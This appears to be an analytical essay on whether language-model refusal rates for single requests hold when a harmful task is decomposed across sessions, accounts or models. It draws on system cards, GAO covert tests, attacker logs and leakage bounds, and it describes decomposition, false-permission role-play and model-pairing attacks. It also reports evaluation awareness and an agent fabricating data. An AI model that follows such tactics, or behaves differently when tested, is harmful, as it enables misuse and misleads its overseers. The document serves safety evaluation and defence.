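# Do language model safety results for single requests hold when a harmful task is split into steps?

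## Single requests, decomposed tasks and what a safety result measures

A safety result for a language model is a measured rate at which the model refuses, or fails to carry out, harmful tasks under stated test conditions. Developers publish these results with new models, and buyers, regulators and outside auditors use them to judge whether a model is fit to deploy. Most of the tests present each harmful task whole, in a single prompt, but people who misuse models do not always ask that way. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) describe misuse spread over many separate queries, each ordinary on its own, and argue that tests built on openly harmful requests fail to capture it. A developer with a sound result on whole tasks may therefore know little about how the model handles the same tasks when they are split into steps.

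### How a model comes to refuse

A language model first learns to predict text from a large body of writing. After this stage alone, it will continue almost any text, including harmful instructions. Developers then train it on example conversations, some of which pair harmful prompts with refusals. In a later round, human raters or other models score alternative answers against a written policy, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns input into output) to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers also include harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, so that the model does not refuse legitimate questions, such as a chemist's questions about chemistry. The trained model has a statistical tendency to decline certain kinds of text, and its only evidence about a user's purpose is the text it receives.

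Many commercial services add filters, separate programs that classify text as allowed or disallowed. An input filter checks the prompt before the model processes it, and an output filter checks the reply before it reaches the user. A filter can stop what the model's own training lets through, so the model alone and the complete service can have different refusal rates. Neither training nor filtering stops every harmful request. One reason, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, is that generative AI "cannot easily distinguish harmless requests from malicious instructions".

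### How testers obtain the rates

Testers send a model a set of harmful tasks, one at a time, and pass each reply to a judge, which may be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a classifier or another language model. The refusal rate is the share of tasks the model declines. The attack success rate is the share of attempts or tasks in which the attacker fully reaches the harmful goal, as the test defines it. The two rates need not add up to 100%, because a model can agree to a task and then fail at it, which counts as neither. A model can also decline late, after providing most of what the attacker wanted. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, draws on covert tests of four leading chatbots. The prompts triggered safeguards on all four platforms, but each still produced a feasible attack plan in under 12 hours.

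An attack success rate is an estimate, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out, and the reader has to know what it estimates. With one attempt per task, the observed rate is

ASR = (1/n) × Σ J(L(Pᵢ), Pᵢ)

where P₁ to Pₙ are the harmful prompts, L(P) is the model's reply and J is the judge's verdict, 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The quantity of interest is α = E[s(L(P), P)], the probability of success over the whole range of such tasks, with s as the true standard of harm that J only approximates. To pin down α, a tester has to state the standard of success, the range of harmful goals and the conditions of the attack. Most jailbreak studies (a jailbreak is a prompt or technique that gets a model past its refusal training) simply equate safety with refusal.

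The reported success rate also depends on the number of tries. An attack with a 5% chance of working on each try has about a 64% chance of working at least once in twenty independent tries. Testers who count an attack as successful if any of twenty tries works will therefore report a far higher rate than testers who count single tries, for the same model and attack.

Automated judges also disagree about which attacks succeeded. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight automated judges over the same 1,040 replies from two older Meta models, Llama-2 and Llama-3. The attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge and the model. A human annotator's labels gave 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3. One judge rated Llama-2 as the weaker model, while another rated Llama-3 as weaker, largely because it flagged refusals that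 mentioned bombs or weapons. Changing the cutoff on a five-point harm scale lowered one judge's rate from 4.6% to 1.3%.

Wan and colleagues also compared this attack with a much stronger one. All eight judges rated the second attack stronger, by 58 to 91 points depending on the judge. A gap of a few points between two safety results may therefore come from the judge alone. If the gap is forty points, the order of the results is probably right, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

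### From one request to several accounts

The attack scope is the unit over which an attacker spreads a harmful task. Planning a surprise party is a harmless example of why it matters. The organizer orders a cake from a baker, borrows a spare key from a neighbor and asks a colleague when the guest of honor leaves work. Each request is ordinary, so none of them has reason to suspect a party. If the organizer made all three requests to the neighbor in one conversation, the neighbor would probably guess.

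| Attack scope | What the attacker sends | What a safeguard has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| One request | The whole task in one prompt | The whole task |
| One conversation | A series of messages, each of which can respond to the last reply | The new message and the conversation so far |
| Several separate sessions | Pieces of the task in unconnected conversations | One piece, unless the service keeps and compares a user's past requests |
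| Several accounts or models | Pieces under different identities, or to different models | One piece, or an incomplete set of pieces |

A stateful monitor is a safeguard that judges a user's requests together over time. It can help when one account links the sessions. According to *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026), the monitor has much less information when the attacker uses several accounts, and blocking the pieces of a harmful task would also block ordinary users, who ask for many of the same ones. *Divide, Consult, Conquer* (Salem, 2026) examines the use of several models, where a weaker model without safeguards gets help from a stronger model that has them.

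### Multi-turn attacks and decomposed tasks

A direct request gives the model the whole harmful task in one prompt. A multi-turn attack spreads the attempt over one conversation, in which the attacker can react to each reply. A decomposed task is a harmful task split into harmless-looking pieces that reach the model separately.

Reports often group multi-turn attacks and decomposed tasks under a label such as "multi-step", although the model has different information in the two settings. In a conversation, the model sees the earlier messages with each new one, so it can decline the eighth message because of the first seven. Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) built a set of 253 decomposable tasks for AI agents, which are models that operate software tools. Their paper, *Hidden in Plain Sight*, distinguishes decomposed tasks from multi-turn attacks on the basis that the pieces of a decomposed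 task need not share a conversation or any record of earlier turns. A task split into innocent-looking messages inside one conversation still counts as a multi-turn attack, because the model has the history.

The distinction can make a large difference to the result. Brown and colleagues put fifty difficult biosecurity questions to OpenAI's GPT-5 and measured the share of correct answers an attacker could obtain. It was 1.3% for direct requests, 13.0% for a multi-turn attack and 45.3% for decomposed tasks. An evaluator who tested only conversations would have missed most of the increase. However, part of the increase comes from guessing, because the questions were multiple choice. A refusal scores nothing, but an attacker with no help would still guess some answers right.

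A model is usually counted as refusing a decomposed task if it declines any one piece. Kothamasu and colleagues gave three filter models each piece without its neighbors, and the filters passed about 97% of the pieces. The tasks had six pieces on average. If a filter flags 3% of pieces, and its flags fall independently, it will flag at least one piece in about 17% of six-piece tasks. The same filter can therefore be reported as flagging 3% of pieces or 17% of tasks, so a reader has to check which of the two a published figure counts.

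### Why one result has to stand for others

A model family is a group of models from one developer with related training, such as the sizes and versions of GPT-5 or Claude. Testing a family of five models against four attack scopes takes twenty sets of tests, and each new version adds four more. Decomposed tasks also take more work to test than direct requests, because someone must split each task, run every piece and combine the answers.

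A buyer may want to deploy a small, cheap model when the published safety result covers a large one. A regulator has to decide whether an updated model needs new tests. Both would save a lot of testing if a result for one model also applied to related models. Shared training gives some reason to hope that it does, but models in the same family differ in size, later safety training and the filters around them.

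### What investigators have found in real misuse

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, detected an espionage operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against roughly 30 organizations, with a handful of confirmed intrusions. The group's software split the campaign into technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own, and Claude worked on them without the wider malicious context. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It also overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, so the attackers had to check its output.

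Besides splitting the task, the operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms running defensive tests. Anthropic calls this role-play the key to getting Claude to take part, so the case cannot show how much the operators could have done by splitting alone. It is more informative about detection, because sustained activity eventually exposed the campaign, and tests of single requests do not produce this kind of evidence.

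Anthropic could observe only its own models, and only an operation that it caught. Its later report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. By then the same method had spread to every class of actor in its cyber investigations, from state services to lone individuals. Publicly available frameworks reproduced much of the tooling, so an attacker no longer needs the skill to build it.

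The misuse described in the same account involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. None involved the Fable or Mythos-class models, except one case of illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's outputs. Anthropic mentions additional safeguards against harmful cyber tasks. We can't tell from a count of detected cases whether the difference reflects stronger safeguards, fewer users or better concealment, but the difference is a reason not to assume that one model's record applies to others in the same family.

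Talos, Cisco's threat-intelligence group, collected and analyzed prompt logs that attackers had left on machines. Its August 2026 report, *Keep going bro, you've got this*, lists splitting work across sessions and files as an effective way past safeguards, but as one method among several. A plain claim of permission was usually enough. One toolkit for unattended intrusions divided its campaigns among more than a dozen narrowly defined agents, and the group found little or no sign that the models refused. Talos attributes this to safeguards evaluating each request on its own.

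In another log, the model began to object as the purpose of an attacker's traffic-flooding tool became clear, and it kept objecting, but it had already delivered the basic tool. A tester who checked only whether the model refused at some point would score that conversation as safe. In a different case, a model refused and the attacker switched to an unrestricted one, which completed the task.

The logs come only from attackers careless enough to leave them behind, and Talos reports individual cases rather than rates. The logs still help in judging how much decomposition matters, because an attacker has no need to split a task when the whole request works with a false claim of permission attached. The effect of scope matters most for models that reliably refuse whole tasks, which are also the models with the best published safety results.

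### Level and order

The cross-scope gap is the difference between a model's results at two scopes. A matched test measures it cleanly by giving the same model the same harmful goals at both scopes and changing nothing else. Matched tests of several models can show whether a safety result extends to a wider scope. The level carries over if the rate stays about the same, and the order carries over if the models keep their ranking.

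Suppose two hypothetical models from one family, A and B, have attack success rates of 2% and 10% on direct requests. If their rates on decomposed tasks are 3% and 11%, both the level and the ranking carry over. If the rates are 40% and 55%, only the ranking does. A buyer could still use the direct results to choose A over B, but the developer could not cite them to show that attacks on either model rarely succeed. If the rates are 50% and 35%, neither carries over, and a buyer who chose A for its direct result has the model that is easier to misuse when a task is split into steps.

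## Reading a developer's safety claim for the scope it covers

Developers publish most of their safety results in system cards, which are technical reports released with a new model that describe its abilities, safety tests and safeguards. Google calls its version a model card. Launch pages, news stories and sales material often repeat single sentences from these reports. A sentence such as "the model refused 98% of harmful requests" can be accurate and still omit nearly everything a reader needs to judge whether the result applies to a task split into steps.

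### Six questions to ask of a claim

The place to look for the missing conditions is the part of the card that describes the test, since summaries tend to drop them.

1. What did the developer test? It may be the bare model, the model with its filters, or the finished product, which adds standing instructions, tools and rules for accounts.
2. At which scope? "Single-turn" means one request and "multi-turn" means one conversation. "Agentic" means that the model operates tools over many steps, which describes how the model works and leaves open how the attacker divides the task. A harmful agentic task can arrive whole, in one prompt.
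3. On which tasks? The reader needs the kinds of harm, the number of tasks, who wrote them and whether the developer trained the model on similar ones.
4. With how many attempts? A budget of time or money also answers this question.
5. In which version and configuration? One model may be on sale under two names, with different safeguards.
6. What counted as a failure? Some testers count refusals, while others count harmful replies, so that a safe partial answer passes. Some score each reply and others the whole task, a difference that matters most when the task is split.

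Suppose the 98% claim comes from a test in which version 2 of the model, without filters, declined 980 of 1,000 openly harmful prompts. The developer had written the prompts, and each was sent once in a new conversation. The claim would still be true, but few people who knew these details would cite it as evidence about a task that someone spreads over a week of separate sessions.

If the document doesn't answer one of the questions, it is safest to treat that condition as unknown rather than infer the answer from what the developer did with other models. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, which examines cards from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, applies a similar standard. It holds that an outsider should be able to trace the reasoning from a measured behavior to the safety claim, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. If part of that reasoning is missing,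 the reader has only a summary of the company's judgment.

### Anthropic's claims

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, both released on November 9, 2026, are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organizations must apply for access to Mythos. Tests of Mythos don't include Fable's added safeguards, so the results may understate how often Fable blocks harmful requests, and they can't show how well those safeguards handle a harmful task split into steps.

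Anthropic tested Mythos 5, an earlier version, for misaligned behavior, in which it includes cooperation with a user's misuse. It found a low level and concluded that Fable 5's level would be similar because the model was the same. That inference is fair for the model's own tendencies but weaker for the product, since Fable's filters change which requests the model answers.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review that follows the order of the 5.2 system card, shows that the card has separate sections on safeguards and harmlessness and on agentic safety. The agentic section includes prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in material that the model reads. A good result on prompt injection is no evidence about decomposed tasks, where the user is the attacker and the instructions are in plain view. The card also reports exercises in which expert teams worked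 on biological problems with Mythos 5.2. These exercises measure what the model can contribute, which readers need to know to judge how serious a failure would be, but they don't measure whether it refuses.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports results for the previous version, Mythos 5.1, separately for single requests, conversations and claude.ai, the company's chat service. This is good practice because readers can check whether the model does worse in conversations. Fable 5.1 reuses Fable 5's biological safeguards, so part of the case for its safety depends on the earlier model.

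Cards for other Claude models follow the same pattern. Anthropic reports single-turn and multi-turn behavior separately for Claude Opus 5, with Opus 4.8 as the comparison. Opus 5 has the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that Opus 5 may look for vulnerabilities in source code at every level of access. A result for Fable 5's cyber safeguards therefore needs adjusting before it applies to Opus 5.

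Anthropic found that, in multi-turn tests, Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns about the end goal of a request earlier in the conversation than previous models did. The pieces of a decomposed task arrive without that conversation, so this improvement may not help with them at all. Anthropic had also updated part of the multi-turn test set, so comparisons with older cards need to account for the change.

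### OpenAI's and Google's claims

In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes the model as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios". The explanation that follows covers some of the six questions. The tasks were challenging requests from real use and from human red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. OpenAI compared the model with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. A safe answer to an unsafe request counted as a success, so the result is not a refusal rate. The explanation omits the number of attempts and the exact configuration.

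OpenAI says the improvement extends to severe cases where the risk "emerges from the broader context rather than an explicit request". Of the three companies' claims discussed here, this comes closest to describing a split task. However, "context" could mean earlier messages in a conversation, a document the user has supplied or a record of past sessions, and only the last of these would help when the pieces are sent in separate conversations.

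OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, covers GPT-6 Astra. A buyer of the later GPT-6.2 Astra needs results for that version or an argument for why the old ones still hold. OpenAI made this type of argument in December 2025, when its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* described the safety approach for the GPT-5.2 models as largely the same as for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. However, the same approach can still produce models with different refusal rates.

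Google DeepMind puts the full results of its frontier evaluations in safety reports and summarizes them in model cards. According to its *Model cards*, the company updated the card for Gemini 4 Argon on October 13, 2026. Because the card is a summary, a detail missing from it does not prove that Google skipped the test. Someone who wants to know which scopes Google tested for Argon should start with the safety report.

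A reader may have to check more than one model card when looking for the scope of a safety claim. In the known limitations section of the card for *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, a smaller Google DeepMind model, Google writes that it is working on resistance to jailbreaks and has recently strengthened its safeguards. It gives no rate for this claim and does not state its scope. For more on limitations and acceptable use, Google refers the reader to the card for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

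The table sets out the claims discussed so far. Its third column is about these particular results, and a developer may have other evidence.

| Document | Result or statement | Scopes it leaves open | Link to another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, launch page for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Fable has strong cyber and biology safeguards | All, since the statement names none | Fable and Mythos are one model with different safeguards |
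| Anthropic, card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Separate results for single requests, conversations and claude.ai | Separate sessions; several accounts or models | Fable 5.1 reuses Fable 5's biological safeguards |
| Anthropic, card for Opus 5 | Separate results for single requests and conversations | Separate sessions; several accounts or models | Safeguards match Fable 5's, with one change |
| Anthropic, card for Sonnet 5 | Earlier concern about the end goal of a conversation | Separate sessions; several accounts or models | Safeguards resemble those of Opus 4.7 and 4.8 |
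| OpenAI, safety overview for GPT-6 Astra | Safer replies, including where harm emerges from context | Separate sessions, unless "context" includes them; several accounts or models | Improvement is relative to GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Google DeepMind, card for Gemini 3.7 Flash | Strengthened safeguards | All, since the statement names none | Refers to Gemini 3.6 Flash for limitations |

None of these results is a rate for decomposed tasks. The most specific ones cover only single conversations, and in the GPT-5 experiment by Brown and colleagues described above, most of the increase in correct answers appeared only once the experiment went beyond a single conversation.

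### How a true claim comes to be read too widely

The simplest way to misread a safety claim is to repeat its headline rate without the conditions. *Section 8*, a summary of the appendix to Claude Mythos Preview's card, reports that this earlier model gave a harmless response to 97.84% of harmful single-turn requests. Shortening that to "98% safe" leaves out the fact that the requests were single-turn. It also hides the difference from Opus 4.6, which scored 1.4 percentage points higher. That gap means Mythos Preview's share of harmful responses was nearly three times as large. Anthropic had also added one category of harm to the tests, split another and merged two more, so the overall rate is not directly comparable with one from an older card.

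The tested configuration may also differ from the one a customer uses. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) reports that users complained in July that Fable 5 had become less capable. An outside testing group then showed that the model had not changed, and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. paddo also reports that in Anthropic's own attack tests of the 5.1 models, every successful attack ran on the fallback model, which takes over when the safeguards are triggered.

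This makes any result for "Fable" harder to interpret. Openly harmful requests in biology or cybersecurity are the most likely to set off the classifier, so a test made up of such requests may largely measure the classifier and the fallback model. Harmless-looking pieces of a harmful task would set it off less often, so the stronger model would answer more of them. The tester and the attacker could therefore be using different models under the same product name.

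The safeguards also affect ordinary work. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. paddo attributes the gap to cyber safeguards that interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. A sales document that quotes Mythos's ability and Fable's safety would combine results that no single product offers.

The third problem is a test set that resembles the training data. Developers often use the same usage-policy categories to sort prompts for refusal training and for testing. A high score then shows that the model has learned to decline that style of request. It is weaker evidence about requests that have the same purpose but look different. The steps of a decomposed task are an extreme case. A reader should look for tests that the developer wrote after training. OpenAI revised the alignment section of the GPT-6 Astra card six days after publication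 to identify which of its evaluations were written after training.

Independent tests give reason for caution. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, a study by the research organization FAR.AI, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that the model refused nearly all direct requests but did not maintain that rate in another kind of test. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that in July 2026 two other models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, withstood every attack tried, with no universal jailbreak found below an estimated cost of $14,000. That claim is easier to interpret than a refusal rate alone because it includes the attacker's budget.

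A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding in the 5.2 system card that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of the transcripts from an automated behavioral audit, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behavior. The audit is not a refusal test, so the 43% cannot be used to correct a refusal rate. But the finding makes it harder to assume that a model treats real users as it treats testers, particularly when the test prompts are blunt enough to be recognizable.

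### The GAO's covert tests

GAO's covert tests show that a product can refuse at first and still provide dangerous information. In spring 2026, GAO tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Two produced information for a mass-casualty bombing, and the other two produced information for an attack on the electrical grid. The safeguards denied requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but GAO got around them with common techniques. GAO used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check whether the plans were feasible.

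Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, reports that the investigators posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. They began with prewritten prompts from government, nonprofit and academic sources, which failed on all four platforms. They then improvised follow-ups based on each system's answers, and these worked. A test that used only the prewritten prompts would have recorded refusals on all four platforms.

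OpenAI's response to the findings illustrates the last of the six questions. The company reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the exercise and judged that three (0.9%) fell short of its current policy. But the investigators still ended up with feasible information, so ChatGPT failed by that measure. The results differ partly because OpenAI counted individual replies and GAO assessed the whole exercise. They may also differ because OpenAI applied its own policy, while GAO asked whether someone could carry out the plan.

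The same six questions apply to the GAO tests. GAO tested consumer products, using accounts that began on free plans and in some cases moved to paid ones. The investigators reacted to the chatbots' answers, so these were multi-turn attacks. GAO did not publish its techniques, so the tests can't show what splitting a task across separate sessions would add. It tested each platform once, on one scenario, with a limit of 24 working hours. The attacks succeeded in all four tests, which shows that such failures happen, but four tests are too few to give a precise rate. GAO also did not disclose which company's product was which, so readers can't use the results to rank them.

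The companies have all pointed out that their products have changed since the tests were run in the spring, so the results may not describe the current services. Only repeating the tests would show whether the changes fixed the problem.

### The developers' reply

Developers have a good answer to much of this criticism. A refusal rate measures one of several layers of protection. A model that answers a harmless-looking piece of a task has done what it should, and connecting the pieces is the job of systems that monitor accounts over time. On this view, critics shouldn't fault a single-request result for leaving out split tasks, which the developer never set out to test. Developers also hold that the claims in their cards go no further than the tests support.

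The companies' own wording supports the first part of this reply, since neither presents refusal as its only defense. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI listed training to refuse harmful cyber requests, further protections against misuse, and monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorized activity. Anthropic's Fable uses the same model as Mythos with safeguards around it, and Anthropic restricts who may use the more permissive configuration.

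The claim about accounts needs separate evidence. In its description, OpenAI does not specify whether its monitoring can connect harmless-looking requests from different sessions, or how often it succeeds. The GAO exercise provides limited evidence on timing. Brinsa reports that one company suspended the investigators' account after testing had ended and two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day, although GAO could not tell whether those deletions were safeguards or errors. The investigators already had the information by then. Late enforcement does little against an attacker who only needs an answer, though it can still cut short a long operation, as it did in the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in 2025.

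The last part of the reply is true of some passages and doubtful for others. OpenAI warns in the alignment section of the GPT-6 Astra card that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". A reader who applied that sentence to refusal results would make few of the mistakes described here. The headline in OpenAI's overview, "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios", has no such caveat, and more people are likely to read the headline.

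Anthropic writes on its launch page that Fable's safeguards against misuse allow it "to make it available to all users". Once everyone can use a model, attackers can decide how to spread a harmful task across requests and conversations. Results for single requests and conversations can therefore support only part of the decision to release. The rest depends on how the whole service handles parts of a task that arrive separately, so a buyer or regulator should ask Anthropic for test results on this before treating the refusal rate as a reason for general release.

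## Why safe answers to single requests need not add up to a safe whole

Even if every answer a model gives is safe, a user can sometimes combine those answers into something harmful. In *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025) explain why by distinguishing two kinds of attacker. A security adversary wants the model to produce one forbidden output, such as working malware. A tester can judge each reply by itself, and the model is secure against this attacker if it never produces a forbidden one. An inferential adversary wants to know something and doesn't care which replies supply it, so this attacker can succeed even if every reply is permissible.

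### Measuring what the attacker learns

To score an inferential adversary, Glukhov and colleagues compare the attacker's beliefs before and after the exchange with the model. For a question with one correct answer, the leakage is

L = p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀)

where p₀ is the probability that the attacker gave to the correct answer beforehand, and p₁ is the probability afterwards. The ratio alone would treat a rise from 10% to 90% the same as a rise from 0.1% to 0.9%. Multiplying by p₁ makes the larger rise count a hundred times as much (about 1.98 against 0.02, with natural logarithms), which makes sense because an attacker who is 0.9% sure of an answer still has little to act on.

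In the experiments, the attacker was a small language model that could ask a larger one up to six questions. On one biology question, the probability the attacker assigned to the correct answer rose from 10% to 98.5% after three replies, a leakage of about 2.25. Overall, splitting the questions yielded more information than a standard jailbreak and set off the safety filters less often. The models date from 2024, so the results are more useful as a demonstration of the method than as a guide to current systems.

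A defense against this kind of attacker has to limit leakage. Suppose a safeguard keeps the expected leakage from any single exchange to at most ε, whatever the attacker asks or already believes. Glukhov and colleagues prove that over k exchanges in separate conversations, the total expected leakage Lₖ satisfies

Lₖ ≤ kε + D₂ + D₃ + … + Dₖ

The term kε is the sum of the allowances for the k exchanges. Each Dⱼ measures how strongly exchange j depends statistically on earlier exchanges, given the attacker's starting beliefs. If the exchanges are independent in this sense, the D terms are zero and the total can't exceed kε.

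The D terms matter when replies reveal something only in combination. Suppose one reply contains a random four-digit number, and another contains the last four digits of the sum of that number and a door code. Neither reply by itself reveals anything about the code, so ε is zero. Someone who has both can find the code by subtraction, and the whole leak is in D₂. A safeguard that checked the two replies separately would pass both, however strict it was.

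The bound is an upper limit, so six exchanges may leak far less than 6ε. Using it also requires knowing ε. A refusal rate doesn't provide ε, because it doesn't measure how much an attacker can learn from the requests the model answers. To find ε for a commercial model, a developer would have to work out the worst case over every possible prompt and every attacker's prior knowledge.

Even if a developer could enforce such a limit, doing so would make the model less useful. Glukhov and colleagues describe a simple safeguard that returns the model's real answer with probability t and an uninformative reply otherwise. To keep leakage per question within ε, t must be no more than ε divided by the largest leakage any single answer could cause. Suppose the largest leakage is 2 and the developer wants a total of at most 0.5 over six independent questions. Then ε is 0.5/6, and t is at most about 4%.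 Ordinary users would get a real answer about once in 24 tries on any topic where the safeguard was active. The developer could restrict it to sensitive topics, but those include much of what chemists and security engineers need to ask about.

### The comparison with differential privacy

Privacy researchers faced a similar problem earlier. Organizations used to protect people in a dataset by removing names and other identifiers, and attackers re-identified them by combining the data with other sources. Differential privacy is a mathematical standard that limits what each answer can reveal. The data holder adds random noise to answers about a database, so that no one person's record has much effect on the result. Formally, an algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two databases X and X′ that differ in one person's record and any set of results S,

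P[M(X) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(X′) ∈ S] + δ

Here ε limits how much one record can change the probability of a result, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions.

Under differential privacy, if each of k answers is (ε, δ)-private, all of them together are (kε, kδ)-private. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) gives this result for the case where the person asking can choose each query after seeing the earlier answers. *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2015) sets out a tighter bound, which grows roughly with the square root of k when ε is small. For 100 queries with ε = 0.1, the simple rule gives a total ε of 10, and the tighter one gives about 6.3 if the data holder accepts adding one in a million to δ. The loss still grows under both bounds, but the data holder can calculate a worst-case total and stop answering before it passes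 a chosen limit.

No such theorem exists for refusing harmful requests one by one. This approach is closer to the older practice of removing names from data, because it checks each release for obviously forbidden content but doesn't limit what several releases reveal together. A model developer also may not know which requests come from the same attacker, whereas a data holder can count every query to its database.

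The method would be hard to apply to language models. A statistician can still use a slightly inaccurate average, but a program with small random errors may not run. The idea of an explicit total is still useful, because someone who claims that a model is safe across many requests should be able to state what limits that total.

### Safe parts and unsafe combinations

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, considers two capabilities, u₁ and u₂, and a forbidden result f that requires both. A system with only one of these capabilities is safe, but a system with both can reach f. Spera, who works at a company and has a provisional patent on a related verification method, acknowledges that the underlying mathematics is not new. The proof is about what systems can do, not what they refuse to do. Still, tasks that require several capabilities at once seem to be common. In 900 records of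 multi-tool tasks from two public benchmarks, 42.6% contained at least one step with this requirement. Those benchmarks measure general tool use, so the share among harmful tasks could be quite different.

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tested the idea by pairing a capable model that refused harmful requests with a weaker model that usually complied but often lacked the skill. On 300 tasks that called for deliberately insecure code, Claude 3 Opus alone succeeded on none and Llama 2 70B alone on 2% to 3%, but together they succeeded on 43%. GPT-4 judged the results, so the exact figure is uncertain, but only very large judging errors could explain a gap of about 40 points.

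The capable model in this experiment did not malfunction. Jones and colleagues conclude that even a perfectly aligned model can enable harm without producing a malicious output. Better refusal training would prevent this kind of harm only if it also led the model to refuse harmless programming work.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, reach a similar conclusion by considering what information a model has. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive email to get the recipient to open a malicious link or attachment. The email may look just like an ordinary message about an urgent deadline, because the malicious part is on the linked page, which the model is not given. A model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defenses against misuse belong mainly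 outside the model, in tools such as email scanners and in later reviews of accounts, when an analyst may have hundreds of requests to examine.

The essay's title is stronger than its argument. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful however they are used, and that models should refuse to produce them. They also say that aligning models and attacking them in tests have some use. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. Knowing whether the output itself is harmful helps in judging how far a single-request result extends. If it is, an attacker has to ask some model for it at some point, and that model can refuse. If the harm depends on what happens to the output later, the model may never receive a request it should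 refuse.

### How refusals add up over several pieces

A model could still stop many decomposed tasks if it declined an occasional piece, because one refusal can be enough to break the task. Suppose a task has n pieces and the model refuses each one independently with probability q. The model answers every piece with probability

(1 − q)ⁿ

and refuses at least one with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

In tests by Kothamasu and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused 16.6% of decomposed tasks, which had six pieces on average. Suppose a task counts as refused when the model refuses at least one piece, and the model refuses each piece independently with probability q. For a task of six pieces, 1 − (1 − q)⁶ = 0.166, so q is about 3%, close to the share of pieces that the filter models flagged.

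The same formula gives the refusal rate per piece that a model would need in order to stop a chosen share of tasks.

| Share of tasks stopped | 3 pieces | 6 pieces | 9 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21% | 11% | 7% |
| 90% | 54% | 32% | 23% |
| 99% | 78% | 54% | 40% |

To stop 90% of six-piece tasks, the model would have to refuse about 32% of the pieces, roughly ten times the rate implied for GPT-5.6 Sol. If it can't distinguish the pieces from ordinary requests, it will refuse about 32% of those too. For example, if 60 of 10,000 requests of the relevant kinds belonged to ten harmful tasks, the model would stop nine of the tasks and refuse nearly 3,200 ordinary requests. Any ability to tell the two apart would reduce the number of ordinary requests refused, so the result depends on how closely the pieces resemble normal use.

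### Where independence fails

Refusals are unlikely to be independent. One piece of a task may be much more suspicious than the others, or the whole task may touch on a subject that makes the model more likely to refuse. Whatever the pattern, the share of tasks with at least one refusal must lie between the average refusal rate per piece and n times that rate. For six pieces and a 3% rate, that is between 3% and 18%. The share is 3% if the model refuses every piece of some tasks and no piece of the rest, and 18% if no task has more than one refusal.

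To stop 90% of six-piece tasks, a developer would need to refuse at least 15% of the pieces on average. The figure is 32% if refusals are independent, and it could be as high as 90% if they are concentrated in the same tasks. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* proves that a developer can reach the 15% minimum by choosing one necessary piece of each task and directing the refusals at those pieces, provided the developer knows the tasks in advance and the attacker does not try again.

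Refusing one piece of each task still turns away many ordinary requests. The experiments in the same paper cover 91 tasks, split into 365 pieces in total. If ordinary users ask for every piece equally often, refusing one piece per task turns away about 25% of ordinary requests for the same functions. Choosing the pieces that ordinary users request least reduces this to 17.5%, which is well above the paper's acceptable limit of 1%.

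Refusals protect less in all of these cases when an attacker can try again. In the 32% example, an attacker gets all six answers 10% of the time with one try per piece, and about 82% of the time with three independent tries per piece. The cause of a 16.6% refusal rate therefore matters. Resending a refused piece will usually work if the model refuses each piece at random about 3% of the time, but it won't help if one task in six contains a piece that the model always refuses. A tester can tell which explanation is right by sending every piece several times and recording which ones the model declines.

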